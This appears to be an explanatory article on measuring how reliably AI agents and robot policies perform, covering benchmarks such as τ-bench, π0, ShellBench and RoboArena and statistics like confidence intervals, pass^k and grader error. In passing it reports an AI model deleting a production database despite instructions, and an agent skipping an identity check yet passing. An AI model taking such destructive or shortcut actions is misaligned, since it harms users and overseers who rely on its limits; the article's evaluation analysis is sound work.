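# Measuring the real-world reliability of AI models that act through tools and robots

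## What is being tested when a model acts through tools or a robot

An AI model can use software tools to send emails, change database entries, and write and run code, and it can control motors to move objects. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it take actions in several steps. A robot policy is a learned model that turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions into robot movements. Anyone who wants to use such a system needs to know how often it will do the job properly and what happens when it does not. Researchers estimate this by running trials. A trial is one attempt at one task from start to finish, and a grader (a program, a person or another model) decides whether the attempt succeeded.

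Consider two such systems: an agent that handles refunds for an online shop, and a robot arm that clears a table.

### One trial of each

The refund agent comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks. The benchmark includes a mock shop whose database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can reach this database only through 15 tools, seven of which can change it. The agent also has a written policy, which allows a customer to return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. A second language model plays the customer. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop permits only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

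The customer's opening message is the agent's instruction. The agent calls one tool to identify her and another to fetch her order. The text these tools return is its observation, and it lists a steel bottle at $54.04 among other items. The agent has to work out from the product records that the exchange would save $41.64. It should then explain that the policy allows the return or the exchange but not both, give her both figures and ask her to confirm the return. Its action is a call to the return tool with an order number, an item number and a credit card. The tool's code sets the order to "return requested", which is the changed state. After the customer ends the conversation, a grading program passes the trial only if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the numbers 54.04 and 41.64.

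Yao and colleagues also describe a failed trial. A customer said at the start that he wanted to make a couple of exchanges from one order. The agent, running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, exchanged his keyboard and reported success before turning to his thermostat. By then, the order had used its one permitted exchange. Each tool call was correct on its own, but the agent made the first one too early.

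*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes trials of a robot arm in enough detail to follow one closely. The robot policy it tests, also called π0, is from the company Physical Intelligence. In the harder version of its table-clearing task, 12 objects lie on a table, some in awkward positions, such as a chopstick on top of a piece of trash. Trash belongs in one container and dishes in another. The observation consists of an image from a camera on the arm's wrist, an image from a camera looking over its shoulder, the command in words, and the current joint positions. From these, the policy computes the next 50 small movements at once. The arm carries out 16 of them at 20 per second, which takes 0.8 seconds, and then the policy starts again from new images. A five-minute trial therefore contains about 375 rounds of observation and action. The actions change the state of the table, and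 the grade is one point for each object in the right container.

That grade can be high even when the success rate is zero. Ten trials that each end with 11 of the 12 objects sorted would average 92%, though none of them cleared the table. Later papers still use the task. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports ten trials per policy on a 12-object version, and *SC3-Eval* (2026) uses table clearing with three camera views.

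Physical trials also leave more room for disagreement about whether the robot succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down and tip it over. Two called it a failure and the third called it a success.

### The parts behind a score

In both trials the model is one component among several, and each of the others can change the result.

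| Part | Refund agent | Table-clearing arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model | A robot policy |
| Link to the world | The harness: software through which the model reads information, calls tools and acts | Cameras, joints, gripper and motor controller |
| Tools | Functions that read or change the database | The gripper; sometimes a second model that splits "clear the table" into steps |
| Permissions | Which changes the database accepts, and up to what amount | Where the arm may move, how fast and with what force |
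| Human supervision | A clerk who approves refunds, or nobody | A person who can stop the arm and who resets the table |

The clearest recent evidence on the harness comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Changing the harness had a larger effect than changing how much the model reasons. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra with its reasoning effort set to none scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the first. OpenAI had already reported a threefold gain for an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on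 the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in reporting higher scores, but ARC Prize's own measurements also show a large gain from the harness. Each score on this benchmark therefore measures Astra in a particular harness, though the harness may have a smaller effect on tasks other than games.

One response is to name both the harness and the model for each result, as the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) does. Its airline customer-service test ran 14 models in the same harness, which makes the comparison fair, but the ranking holds only for that harness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models with one harness per benchmark, and they acknowledge that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results.

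Permissions also affect the result, though less visibly. In τ-bench, the code behind the tools enforces some rules and leaves others to the agent. For example, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to send a refund to a payment method that the customer does not own. But the airline's cancellation rules exist only in the policy document, so the cancellation tool will carry out a request that breaks them. If the tool's code enforced those rules, the same model could no longer break them.

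Supervision has a similar effect. If the refund agent gets 10 requests in 100 wrong and a clerk catches half of the errors, customers see five errors instead of ten, even though the model hasn't changed. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide use of AI coding assistants to this kind of supervision, since a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. A test without the clerk underestimates the reliability of the supervised system. Including a clerk leads to an overestimate if that clerk is more careful than the company's clerks will be on a busy day.

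### What physical action adds

The mock shop's database returns to exactly the same state before every trial with almost no effort, but physical objects on a table cannot be reset this way. *AutoEval* (2025) describes the conventional arrangement, in which a person supervises the robot throughout the evaluation, resets the scene between trials and scores each attempt. The system it proposes instead uses a learned classifier to judge success, a second policy to undo what the first one did, and fault detection that calls a human when necessary. A reset policy can lift a fork out of a bin, but it cannot repair a broken plate.

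Slow resets keep the number of trials small. The website Understanding Robots reports that the startup Pantograph took a day and a half to complete 160 trials on six robots, or about 27 per robot. The robots also change during testing, so later trials don't run on quite the same hardware as earlier ones. Motors overheat and parts break, and some older robots from Agility Robotics would shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time.

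Physical contact also causes problems, because small differences in friction can determine whether a movement works. A robot from Fauna Robotics could walk on almost every surface, but one high-friction carpet tripped it. Similarly, a gripper trained on clean dishes may fail on one with a film of grease.

Timing also matters for a robot, because a cup that has begun to slip keeps moving while the model works out its next step, whereas the shop's database waits for the language model. Black and colleagues report that computation takes 73 milliseconds. The longer delay comes from the 0.8 seconds during which the arm moves without using new images. A cup that starts to slide just after the cameras take their pictures can slide for most of a second before the policy has any information about it.

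The surroundings are also part of what is being tested, even when nobody means to vary them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measured a shirt-folding policy at 13 successes in 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganized, they ran it again from the same starting positions of the shirt and got 0 successes in 8 trials. If the policy still had a 65% success rate, the probability of eight straight failures would be about 2 in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation. They suspect that some condition changed but do not identify which. The original figure was a correct measurement of the policy and robot in the laboratory as it was before the reorganization.

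Software agents can also take irreversible actions. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. But software testers can work on a copy of the system and restore it, so a destructive action does no lasting damage until the agent is deployed, whereas a robot arm can break things during the test.

### Capability, reliability, robustness and safety

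A system has the capability to do a task if it succeeds in some trials under good conditions. Reliability is how dependably it does the task in the conditions where people use it. Robustness is how well its performance holds up when those conditions change but the right result stays the same, as when a customer rewords a request. Safety, in the narrow sense Rabanser and colleagues adopt, concerns how much harm the system does as it works. They exclude deliberate attacks and the wider question of an AI's values.

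These properties don't always occur together. Two refund agents might each succeed in 80% of trials across 100 kinds of request that arrive equally often. Agent A always fails on the same 20 kinds, while Agent B has a one-in-five chance of failing on any request. Only Agent B has shown it can handle every kind of request. Rabanser and colleagues nonetheless prefer systems like Agent A, because engineers can identify the consistent failures and either fix them or send those requests to a person.

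That preference seems right where staff can recognize the bad requests in advance, but Agent A's success rate depends heavily on what customers ask for. If the 20 bad kinds grow from 20% to 40% of all requests, Agent A's success rate falls to 60% while Agent B's stays at 80%. A company that has not worked out which kinds are bad also gets no benefit from Agent A always failing on the same ones.

It is harder to judge a system that succeeds but does damage on the way. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the right person, so the outcome is fine, but an impostor who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut. A grader that checks only the final database would pass this trial. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own benchmark,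 where an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the policy but can still pass. They call their test "necessary but not sufficient" for success, and accept the weakness in exchange for fast and objective grading.

AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate everyday apps, also tests for unintended changes, according to the comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Robot scoring can miss side effects too. The π0 rubric counts only sorted objects, so an arm that cracks a plate while placing it in the correct bin still earns the full point. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give collisions a separate line on the evaluator's form, and *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) reports damage to the scene separately from the task score (there was none). Separate reporting is an improvement, but someone still has to decide whether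 a trial counts as a success if the robot completes the task but hits something.

### Deployed reliability

Researchers define "reliability" differently. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of the study, relates accuracy to how often systems fail and reliability to how they fail. Measuring the two separately, they find that reliability has not improved as fast as accuracy. Under their approach, an agent that fails every task on every attempt gets a perfect score for consistency of outcome. In classical engineering, by contrast, reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions.

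A buyer of the refund agent needs something close to the engineering sense, with damage included. Deployed reliability is the probability that a system does its task acceptably, without unacceptable side effects, under its operating conditions. Those conditions are the mix of tasks, users, tools, places and faults that the system meets in use. If the mix consists of several kinds of situation, then

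R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each w is the share of one kind of situation in actual use and each p is the probability of an acceptable result in it.

In an invented example, simple returns make up 80% of requests, and the agent handles 98% of them acceptably. Requests that combine a return with an exchange make up 15%, and it handles 80% of those acceptably. The last 5% arrive during a partial database fault, and it handles 40% of those acceptably. Then R = 0.784 + 0.120 + 0.020 = 0.924. After the holidays the shares shift to 50%, 40% and 10%, and R drops to 0.85, even though the agent's success rate on each type of request is unchanged.

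Nobody can measure these quantities directly. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet apply to agents, for three reasons. First, it is unclear what counts as a failure, as the skipped identity check shows. Second, the range of demands is open-ended, since an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. Third, operating conditions change as software, data and users change.

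The second reason is strong for a general assistant with access to the whole web but weaker for the two systems here. A shop has records of past refund requests, and a robot arm in one canteen handles a limited set of dishes, so their owners can estimate the shares in the formula at least roughly. The other two reasons apply fully to both systems. Even with a settled definition of failure and a stable mix, each p is a probability, so estimating it takes several trials.

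Evaluators can measure indicators of different terms of the sum. Repeated trials on a benchmark estimate the p values for the situations in that benchmark. Tests with deliberate faults or reworded requests cover situations that ordinary trials seldom produce, and records from actual use supply the shares. The meaning of "acceptably" depends on the grader and on a judgement of how bad each failure is. An error in any of these affects R. A conventional benchmark score covers only the p values, for a mix of situations that the benchmark's designers chose.

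## Success rate and its uncertainty

The success rate is the share of trials that the grader passes. If a system succeeds in s of n trials, its measured rate s/n is an estimate of p, the probability that it would succeed in another trial under the same conditions. The two differ by luck. If the trials are independent and share the same p, the typical size of that luck follows in a few steps. Score each trial 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, which gives a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the number of successes has a variance of np(1 − p), and dividing the number by n divides its variance by n². The standard error of the success rate is the square root of the result:

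SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a robot arm clears the table in 63 of 70 trials, its measured success rate is 90%, with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. A common rule of thumb for a 95% interval takes 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives 83% to 97%. That rule assumes that errors in the estimate are symmetrical, which they aren't near 100%. The Clopper-Pearson method uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the true success rate at which 63 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which 63 or fewer would. NVIDIA uses this example to introduce its robot simulator RoboLab and gives the 95% interval as 80.5% to 95.9%, so the arm might fail anywhere from about one time in 25 to one time in five.

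With the same 90% success rate over 1,030 trials, the interval narrows to between 88.0% and 91.8%. Making the interval about a quarter as wide takes almost 15 times as many trials, because the width shrinks with the square root of n. Pantograph's six robots would need nearly ten days to run 1,030 trials at their current pace. Physical tests are usually far smaller. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each robot policy ten trials per task in the physical part of its benchmark. Nine successes in ten would give a Clopper-Pearson interval from 55% to 99.7%.

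### Many trials at few tasks

These intervals assume that every trial is a fresh draw from the work the system will face. Suppose instead that the 70 trials were ten attempts at each of seven tasks. If the arm always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, the second attempt at a task adds nothing to the first, and the test contains seven pieces of information. If every task is equally hard for it, all 70 trials count in full. For cases in between, statisticians use

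effective number of trials = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of trials per task and ρ is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. With ρ = 0.5, the 70 trials are worth about 13 trials at 13 different tasks.

The formula applies when the goal is to predict how the system will do on other tasks of the same sort, as in a shop whose customers keep sending new combinations of requests. Such a shop learns more from testing 70 different requests than from testing seven requests ten times each. A canteen that will only ever ask for those seven jobs, in equal amounts, can instead count all 70 trials.

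### Comparing two systems

There can be good evidence that one system is better than another even when the confidence intervals for their success rates overlap. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports a small physical experiment by the independent evaluator Robocurve, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model directed robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software (95% interval 19% to 81%) and 10 of 10 with a modified version (69% to 100%). Although the intervals overlap, these 20 trials are fairly strong evidence that the software made a difference. If it made none, the chance that all five failures would land in the original group is 252 in 15,504, or 1.6%. Counting an equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to 3.3%.

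Pairing the trials gets more out of them. The evaluator runs both policies from the same starting layout, then moves to the next layout. Here is an invented result for 50 layouts:

| | Policy B succeeds | Policy B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A succeeds | 32 | 8 |
| Policy A fails | 1 | 9 |

Policy A succeeds on 80% of the 50 layouts and policy B on 66% of the same layouts. If we treat the results as two unrelated sets of 50 trials, the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. But on 41 layouts both policies succeeded or both failed, which gives no evidence about which is better. On the other nine, only A succeeded on eight and only B on one. If the policies were equally good, each would be equally likely to win each of those nine, and a split at least this uneven would occur 3.9% of the time. Comparing the policies layout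 by layout reduces the margin to about 11 points, which excludes a difference of zero.

Pairing only works if the two trials start alike. Chen and colleagues lay a transparent image of the target layout over the live camera view so that the person resetting the table can put each object back in place. Three people then score every recording without knowing which policy produced it. Running the two policies close together in time also matters. The shirt-folding policy that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested failed every trial after someone reorganized the laboratory. If they had tested one policy before the reorganization and another after it, they would have attributed the difference in results to the policies.

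Robot trials are slow, so evaluators want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they run an ordinary test after every batch and stop at the first significant result, they are more likely to find a difference where none exists. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of declaring a difference between two equal policies rises from 5% to about 14%. A sequential test accounts for repeated checks with a stopping rule set in advance. In the version statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the evaluator compares two hypotheses, for example that policies A and B are equal, so that A wins half of the layouts where only one succeeds, or that A wins 80% of them. Each win for A multiplies a running ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each loss multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the policies are equal, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator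 checks. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare A better if the ratio reaches 20, or give up on an advantage that large if it falls to 1/20.

Seven straight wins are enough, since 1.6⁷ is about 27. Eight wins and one early loss give 17.2, just short of the threshold, so the evaluator would have to continue even though the same result would suffice in a fixed test of 50 layouts. A test that can stop early requires stronger evidence. This trade-off is worthwhile when one policy is much better, because the test then tends to end soon.

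### Ranking without a rate

Matching two consecutive trials on one table is much easier than matching hundreds of trials across several buildings. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole evaluation on such pairs. Evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons, all with the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a central server supplied two of seven policies without naming them. The evaluator set up a scene and wrote an instruction of their choice, then ran the two policies one after the other from closely matched starts. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which they preferred and explained why.

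A ranking comes out of them by way of the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every policy an ability score θ and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. The basic model treats all comparisons as if conditions were the same, but a very hard task makes both policies fail and gives little information about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore add a set of hidden task types, each with its own difficulty and its own adjustment for each policy, and estimate these from the preferences too.

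Only differences between the θ values matter in the basic model, so the ranking does not give success rates. Suppose one policy succeeds in 10% of trials and a rival in 5%, their outcomes are independent, and the evaluator always prefers the one that succeeded. Excluding ties, the better policy wins 68% of comparisons. A policy with a 95% success rate wins the same share against a rival with 90%. The gap in ability is therefore identical for both pairs, even though the first pair is useless in a canteen and the second might be acceptable.

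RoboArena's paired comparisons ranked the policies well. To get a reference ranking, Atreya and colleagues had the evaluators run the other five policies in every scene too, for 4,284 trials in all, and averaged the progress scores. The ranking from the paired comparisons agreed with this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks with 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The setup somewhat favoured RoboArena, though, because the reference came from the same scenes and evaluators as the paired comparisons, while the conventional test used its own. The evaluators' preferences also partly reflect taste. They often gave two policies equal progress scores and still preferred one because it moved more quickly or confidently.

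### One hundred everyday tasks

Software agents are cheap enough to test on a much larger scale. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants into clusters and had developers turn common ones into 100 tasks, such as arranging an appointment or checking a bill. The agent typically starts with about 190 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. In November 2026, *ShellBench* tested 12 models in five harnesses, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model did not run in one harness, which left 59 model-harness combinations and 53,100 trials.

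GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 62.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 61.9% and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at 61.4%. GPT-6 Luna had the lowest rate of the 12 models, at 18.8%.

Each model's success rate comes from around 4,500 trials, which would give a margin of 1.4 points by the simple formula. The actual margin is much wider because the trials cover only 100 tasks. With the harness and effort level fixed, Astra passed all three attempts at 48.8% of tasks and failed all three at 24.9%, which implies a correlation between attempts at the same task (ρ) of about 0.63. Three hundred trials on 100 tasks therefore give about as much information as 133 trials each on a different task, and more attempts at the same 100 tasks could not raise that number above 160. As a prediction for new everyday tasks, Astra's 62.5% is uncertain by about seven points either way. The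 margin on a difference between two models is smaller because they attempted the same tasks, but the 1.1-point gap among the top three is too small to show which would lead on a new set.

The harness mattered less than it did on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, average scores ranged from 42.9% with Anthropic's Claude Code to 45.2% with the open-source OpenClaw. The model accounted for 95.7% of the variation between model-harness combinations, and the harness for 0.4%. This difference is partly due to the inclusion of models as weak as Luna. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%.

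An average over models also hides the fact that different models do better in different harnesses. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 63.0% in OpenClaw and 53.2% in Claude Code, while Claude Fable 5.2 did slightly better in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. Astra led Fable by 4.3 points in the harness Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code, so someone choosing between those two models would need to know which harness they will run in.

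Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1% in Claude Code, against an average of 47.4% over all harnesses, mainly because it left no files in 18.9% of its Claude Code trials and so failed every criterion in them. Without those trials, its success rate would be 47%, almost exactly its average. The cause may be a fixable fault in the connection between the model and the harness. Missing files don't explain GPT-6.1 Sol's drop, because it left no files in only 1% of its Claude Code trials.

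Koc and several co-authors maintain OpenClaw, so readers may be wary of its first place. OpenClaw leads Pi by one hundredth of a point.

### What counts as a success

In one ShellBench task, a user called Zainab wants one restaurant for dinner with three friends after work. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but an email shows that someone has hired it for a private event. Another restaurant, which is Thai, has a booking at the farther of its two branches. The guests have allergies, a budget and a time limit. Zainab asks for a short note that names the choice, rules out the options that almost fit and lists the exact files that support the decision on budget and timing.

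Agents attempted this task 531 times. They chose the right venue in 522 attempts (98.3%) and met all nine of the grader's criteria in 152 (28.6%). Another 331 attempts failed only because the note did not name the required files, so 91.0% would have passed without that criterion. Any of these three percentages could be defended as the success rate.

Zainab asked for the files and might need them to check the agent's work, so there is a reason for the strict grade. But all-or-nothing grading gives a note with the right restaurant and a missing file name the same score as a note that sends four people to a closed bistro. Which rate to use depends on what the user would have to do next. The 98.3% rate is closer to Zainab's experience if she would just go to dinner, and the 28.6% rate is closer if she has to justify the choice to someone else.

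The effect extends beyond the dinner example. When Koc and colleagues rescored the same work by the agents without the benchmark's criteria on naming sources and on outdated information, Astra rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and Luna from 18.8% to 38.4%. OpenAI's harness Codex moved from fourth place to first, and OpenClaw from first to fourth.

Robot tests have the same problem in two forms. First, partial credit can make a mean score higher than the success rate. In the simulated humanoid benchmark that Laurente-Ticong describes, GPT-6.2 Astra has a mean score of 71 out of 100 but completed only 61 of its 100 attempts. Second, the definition of success can leave something out. NVIDIA describes a policy that had to put all the plastic bottles in a bin. It put in all the bottles and also an orange, and the grader, which checked for bottles, counted this as a success.

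### When the grader is wrong

Even with an agreed definition, the grader can misapply it. Let a be the probability that the grader passes a trial that really failed, and b the probability that it fails a trial that really succeeded. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate will be close to

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

and, if a and b are known, the true rate is p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b). No number of extra trials removes this error. A confidence interval around q only becomes narrower around the wrong value.

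ShellBench provides data for estimating a and b. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks, criterion by criterion. Koc and colleagues asked people to grade a sample of these criteria without seeing the model's verdicts, and obtained a human label for 278. The model had passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people marked as failed, and had failed 16 of the 202 that people marked as passed. Taken at face value, these counts give an a of 15.8% and a b of 7.9%. At those rates, an agent that met a criterion 90% of the time would be graded as meeting it 84.5% of the time, and one that met it 50% of the time would be graded as meeting it 54% of the time.

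But those values of a and b don't hold for the whole benchmark, because Koc and colleagues chose the criteria partly by the model's verdict, which fixed in advance how many passes and fails the sample would contain. Such a sample is better suited to showing how often people agree with each kind of verdict. People confirmed 186 of 198 passes (93.9%) and 64 of 80 fails (80%). To recover a and b, we have to weight these rates by how common each verdict is in the full set. If the model passed 90% of all criteria, for example, a would be about 41% and b about 2%, so the grader would seldom fail good work but would miss about two in five real failures. Even these estimates are rough, since the sample was also stratified by type of criterion.

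Errors on single criteria add up over a whole task. If the grader wrongly fails each met criterion 2.3% of the time, independently of the others, an agent that meets all eight criteria of a task will still fail it 17% of the time. The errors may instead cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, and Koc and colleagues did not have people grade whole tasks. In a separate check, the model graded 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail.

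A program that compares databases, like the grader of τ-bench, gives the same verdict every time, but a person had to write the expected result and may have made mistakes. Users of the benchmark have found faulty tasks in its airline section. If the expected database is wrong, an agent that follows the airline's policy correctly fails every attempt. Five such tasks in a set of 50 would limit a perfect agent to a 90% success rate, and repeated trials would make the errors look like a consistent weakness of the agent. Faulty tasks can also raise an agent's score. If a task is wrongly marked as one the agent should refuse, the expected database is the original one, and an agent that changes nothing can match it. A few faulty tasks hardly matter for a system with a true failure rate of 20%, but at 2% they could account for most of the recorded failures.

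### Averages over different skills

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks in five groups: 12 test generalization to new scenes, 6 test memory, 8 test long sequences of steps, 8 test precision, and 8 test the ability to follow instructions not in the training data. Each policy gets 50 trials per task, or 2,100 in total, so luck has little effect on the overall result. Chen and colleagues published the benchmark in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra existed. In September, Astra briefly took first place on its leaderboard, ahead of specialized robot policies, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

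The average suggested that Astra was the best model for controlling a robot, but its results varied a lot between tasks. Understanding Robots found that it did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and struggled with precise movements. The best specialized policies showed the opposite pattern. Understanding Robots argues that a couple more tasks of the kind Astra finds hard could have put another model first. However, RoboDojo's overall figure is the mean of five group averages, so extra precision tasks would change the precision average without giving precision more weight. The choice of five equally weighted groups therefore matters more than the number of tasks in each. The leaderboard has since listed agents such as Astra separately from specialized robot policies.

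Such an average can mislead a buyer. In an invented example, model X scores 40% on generalization, 50% on memory, 30% on long sequences, 10% on precision and 80% on new instructions, an average of 42%. Model Y scores 50%, 20%, 40%, 50% and 20% in the same categories, an average of 36%. A laboratory needs a robot to insert tubes into racks, a task that is four-fifths precision and one-fifth generalization. With those weights, X succeeds 16% of the time and Y 50%.

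Real results can be just as uneven. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy π0.5, a successor to π0, had a success rate of 28.0% across 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks. Its success rate was 65.7% on tasks that involve counting objects and 10.0% on tasks that depend on working out how an object can be used. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 completed attempts on the humanoid benchmark were also unevenly spread across tasks. According to Laurente-Ticong, it aced four of the ten tasks, including walking through a warehouse and playing a toy piano. If that means ten out of ten on each, it completed 21 of the other 60 attempts. No model, including Astra, got a single item into the washing machine, so the relevant success rate for a laundry is 0%.

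## Consistency over repeated trials

If a humanoid robot has never got an item into a washing machine, a laundry can expect the next attempt to fail. A success rate of 80% is a less useful guide, because very different systems can have it. Agents A and B, the refund agents compared earlier, both had that rate. On a benchmark of ten tasks, Agent A would solve the same eight every time, while Agent B would have an 80% chance of solving each one. Repeated trials of the same tasks can reveal this difference, but a single run of the benchmark can't.

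### Counting repeated successes

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Researchers who study code generation have long used pass@k. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that supplied the refund agent. If each trial at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

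pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The figure for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. For the two agents it comes out as follows:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 80% | 99.2% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 51.2% |
| pass^10 | 80% | 10.7% |

pass@k suits work in which someone can check several attempts and throw away the bad ones, as a programmer does with code that fails its tests. A refund takes effect at once, so a shop has more use for pass^k.

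Pass^3 measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all three trials of the same job, not its chance of getting through any three jobs in a row. Both agents have the same chance, 0.8³ or 51%, of completing three jobs picked at random from the ten, with repeats allowed. But when many customers send the same request, Agent A either succeeds for all of them or fails all of them, while Agent B fails about a fifth of them, and nobody can predict which.

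Evaluators don't know p. They have c successes in n trials, and they can look at every possible group of k trials out of the n. The share of groups in which all the trials succeeded is an estimate of pass^k, and the share with at least one success is an estimate of pass@k:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. RoboDojo allows ten physical trials at a task. A robot policy that succeeds in eight of them has an estimated pass^3 of 56/120, or 47%. Its estimated pass@3 is 100%, since any three trials include at least one success.

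Cubing the measured 80% also gives 51%, but on average cubing overestimates the chance of three successes in a row, because it magnifies lucky results more than unlucky ones. If a policy's true success rate is 80%, the cubes of its measured rates over ten trials average 55%, while the group method averages the correct 51%. The group method needs at least k trials, so it cannot directly estimate the chance of 100 successes in a row from ten trials.

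Repeated trials of a robot task are only approximately identical. A person resetting a table puts the cup down a few millimetres from where it was, so pass^k for a robot policy also reflects how well the policy handles small differences in layout.

### Why three successes in a row are so common

Koc and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of single trials in ShellBench. In groups of three attempts at the same task, with the same harness and effort level, it succeeded at least once in 75.1% of groups and all three times in 48.8%. If every trial had an independent 62.5% chance of success, all three would have succeeded in only 24.4% of groups (0.625³).

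The published percentages also determine how often Astra succeeded exactly once or exactly twice:

| Successes in three trials | Astra | With equal, independent chances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra's results cluster at the two extremes because some tasks are much easier for it than others. Suppose it always solved half of the tasks and had a 25% chance at each of the rest. The average would still be 62.5%, but pass^3 would be 50.8%, close to the real figure, with 50 points coming from the easy half. Some of the variation comes from the harness and the effort level, but probably not much, since Astra's average score differed by about ten points between its best and worst harness and by about four between effort levels.

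By the same figures, two of Astra's attempts at the same task under the same settings would have different results about 18% of the time. Most of this variation doesn't show in the total score, because tasks that change from failure to success offset tasks that change the other way. Koc and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the success rate over the three attempts for each combination of model and harness, and the median was only 2.0 percentage points. An evaluator could therefore run the benchmark twice and get nearly the same score, even though the result had changed on more than one task in six.

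On average across all 59 combinations, a single trial succeeded 44.4% of the time, at least one of three trials succeeded 61.2% of the time, and all three succeeded 28.2% of the time. Sets of three trials therefore had mixed results 33.0% of the time, compared with 26.3% for Astra.

Some of the mixed results may come from the grader rather than the agents. ShellBench's grader sometimes both passed and failed the same piece of work, so an agent that submits equally good work three times may still get different grades. An evaluator could separate the two causes by repeating the trial and grading each piece of work several times.

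Three successes are also weak evidence that a task is safe to hand over. An agent with a 95% chance of completing a task on each attempt will succeed in all of three attempts 86% of the time, but in all of ten attempts only 60% of the time. Some of the tasks behind Astra's 48.8% could be this unreliable.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, tested an agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, six times on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for the agent, meaning that METR predicts it will succeed half of the time on tasks that take a skilled human that long. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded in all six trials on about a third, in none on about a third, and in some on the rest.

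If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, it would have succeeded in all six trials on only 1.6% of them. A success rate near 50% therefore describes neither the typical task nor a clean split between tasks the agent can and can't solve. "Always" here means six successes in six trials, which an agent with a 90% chance of success per trial would achieve 53% of the time.

### How the Princeton study measures consistency

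pass^k rewards success, so an agent that fails every trial scores 0%. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, wanted a measure of consistency that does not depend directly on ability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model attempted each task five times.

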